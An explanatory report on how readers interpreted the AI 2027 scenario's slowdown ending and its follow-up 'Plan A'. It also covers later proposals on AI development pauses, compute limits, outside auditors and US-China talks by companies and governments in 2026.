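Since July 2026, readers seem to have mostly stopped treating the slowdown ending as advice. Mowshowitz describes it as "less a strategy or plan" than a desperate gamble that the authors let succeed. The LessWrong critique calls AI 2027 a forecast and Plan A a statement of what people ought to do. tportal mentions AI 2027 only as a warning about extinction or rule by a single power. The AI Futures Project now links to Plan A at the top of the AI 2027 page, above the old statement that the scenario is not a recommendation.

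Plan A probably did more than the earlier disclaimers to stop readers from treating the slowdown ending as a recommendation, because it gave them an actual recommendation to identify as the authors' plan. But the evidence is limited to people who wrote about Plan A, and they are the most likely to know the difference between it and the slowdown ending.

Plan A is a recommendation that has been judged as a forecast, the opposite of the confusion over AI 2027's slowdown ending. Alexander calls it "a wish list" in *Introducing Plan A*, and the launch post says it is not a prediction, but its own website describes it as "a detailed forecast and recommendation". The German site F-News reports that it describes what should happen, not what probably will, but then concludes that it is unconvincing as a forecast.

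Better-informed readers also found it unclear what the plan recommends. Richard Ngo, who helped improve it before publication, called it an optimistic forecast and said that readers can't tell which parts the authors want and which they included for realism. In the story, the group of countries that regulates AI makes wise decisions, and the LessWrong critic couldn't tell whether the authors expected this or only hoped for it.

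The date of the handover in Plan A, like the Oversight Committee in AI 2027, is part of the story but not exactly what its authors want, which can mislead readers. One commenter in the thread on legislation rejected Plan A partly because humans hand power to AIs in little more than a decade, which the commenter found "indescribably abhorrent". According to Mowshowitz, the authors would also prefer a slower handover.

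Ngo suggested removing the dates. Mowshowitz disagreed, because critics would then have complained that the plan was too vague to assess. In their reply to Krier, the authors admitted they wished they had separated description from recommendation more clearly. They had written a supplement on the plan's assumptions, but they think some blurring is unavoidable in a scenario. They still prefer scenarios to ordinary policy papers, whose authors can avoid definite claims about the future.

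### What companies and governments proposed

According to tportal, Kokotajlo expects an American president to panic about AI at some point and hopes that terms like "Plan A" will already be part of the public debate by then. In the meantime, he suggests smaller measures. Rodriguez and Cox write that these include tracking chips and requiring AI companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 per cent for research.

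Kokotajlo's guess that a tenth of the chips would make research about three times slower gives a rough idea of what this limit would do. A company that had been using half its computing power for research (an invented figure) would keep 40 per cent of its research chips:

speed = 0.4^0.48 ≈ 0.64

Three years of research would then take about four years and eight months. The delay would be shorter if the company kept buying chips faster than it otherwise would have.

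In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, asked for "an extra year or two", which is three to six times the delay in the slowdown ending but at most a fifth of the delay in Plan A. If leads are only about three months, no company could provide that much time alone, so rivals would have to slow down too. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox posted, Kokotajlo said that alignment would probably take more than a year, and he wasn't sure that even a decade would be enough.

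Amodei's proposal relies on outside evaluators working inside the companies, and on cooperation between companies and eventually between countries. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the evaluators and OpenAI promised to do the same. This is much closer to the auditing that Planned Obsolescence expected than to the open research in Plan A.

On 29 September, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed an agreement at the White House that is weaker than Plan A. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves, with internal controls and an outside auditor. It is voluntary and includes neither a fixed delay nor Chinese inspectors.

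Four days earlier, the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Officials could use these to negotiate something like Plan A, which depends on constant contact between the two governments. But a dialogue doesn't delay AI development until it produces limits that each side can check, and in the slowdown ending, American and Chinese diplomats also hold talks in December 2027 but fail to agree.

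Plan A made an industry-wide pause part of an international agreement. By November, four months after publication, its authors had much shorter forecasts and were asking for the pause first and the agreement afterwards.
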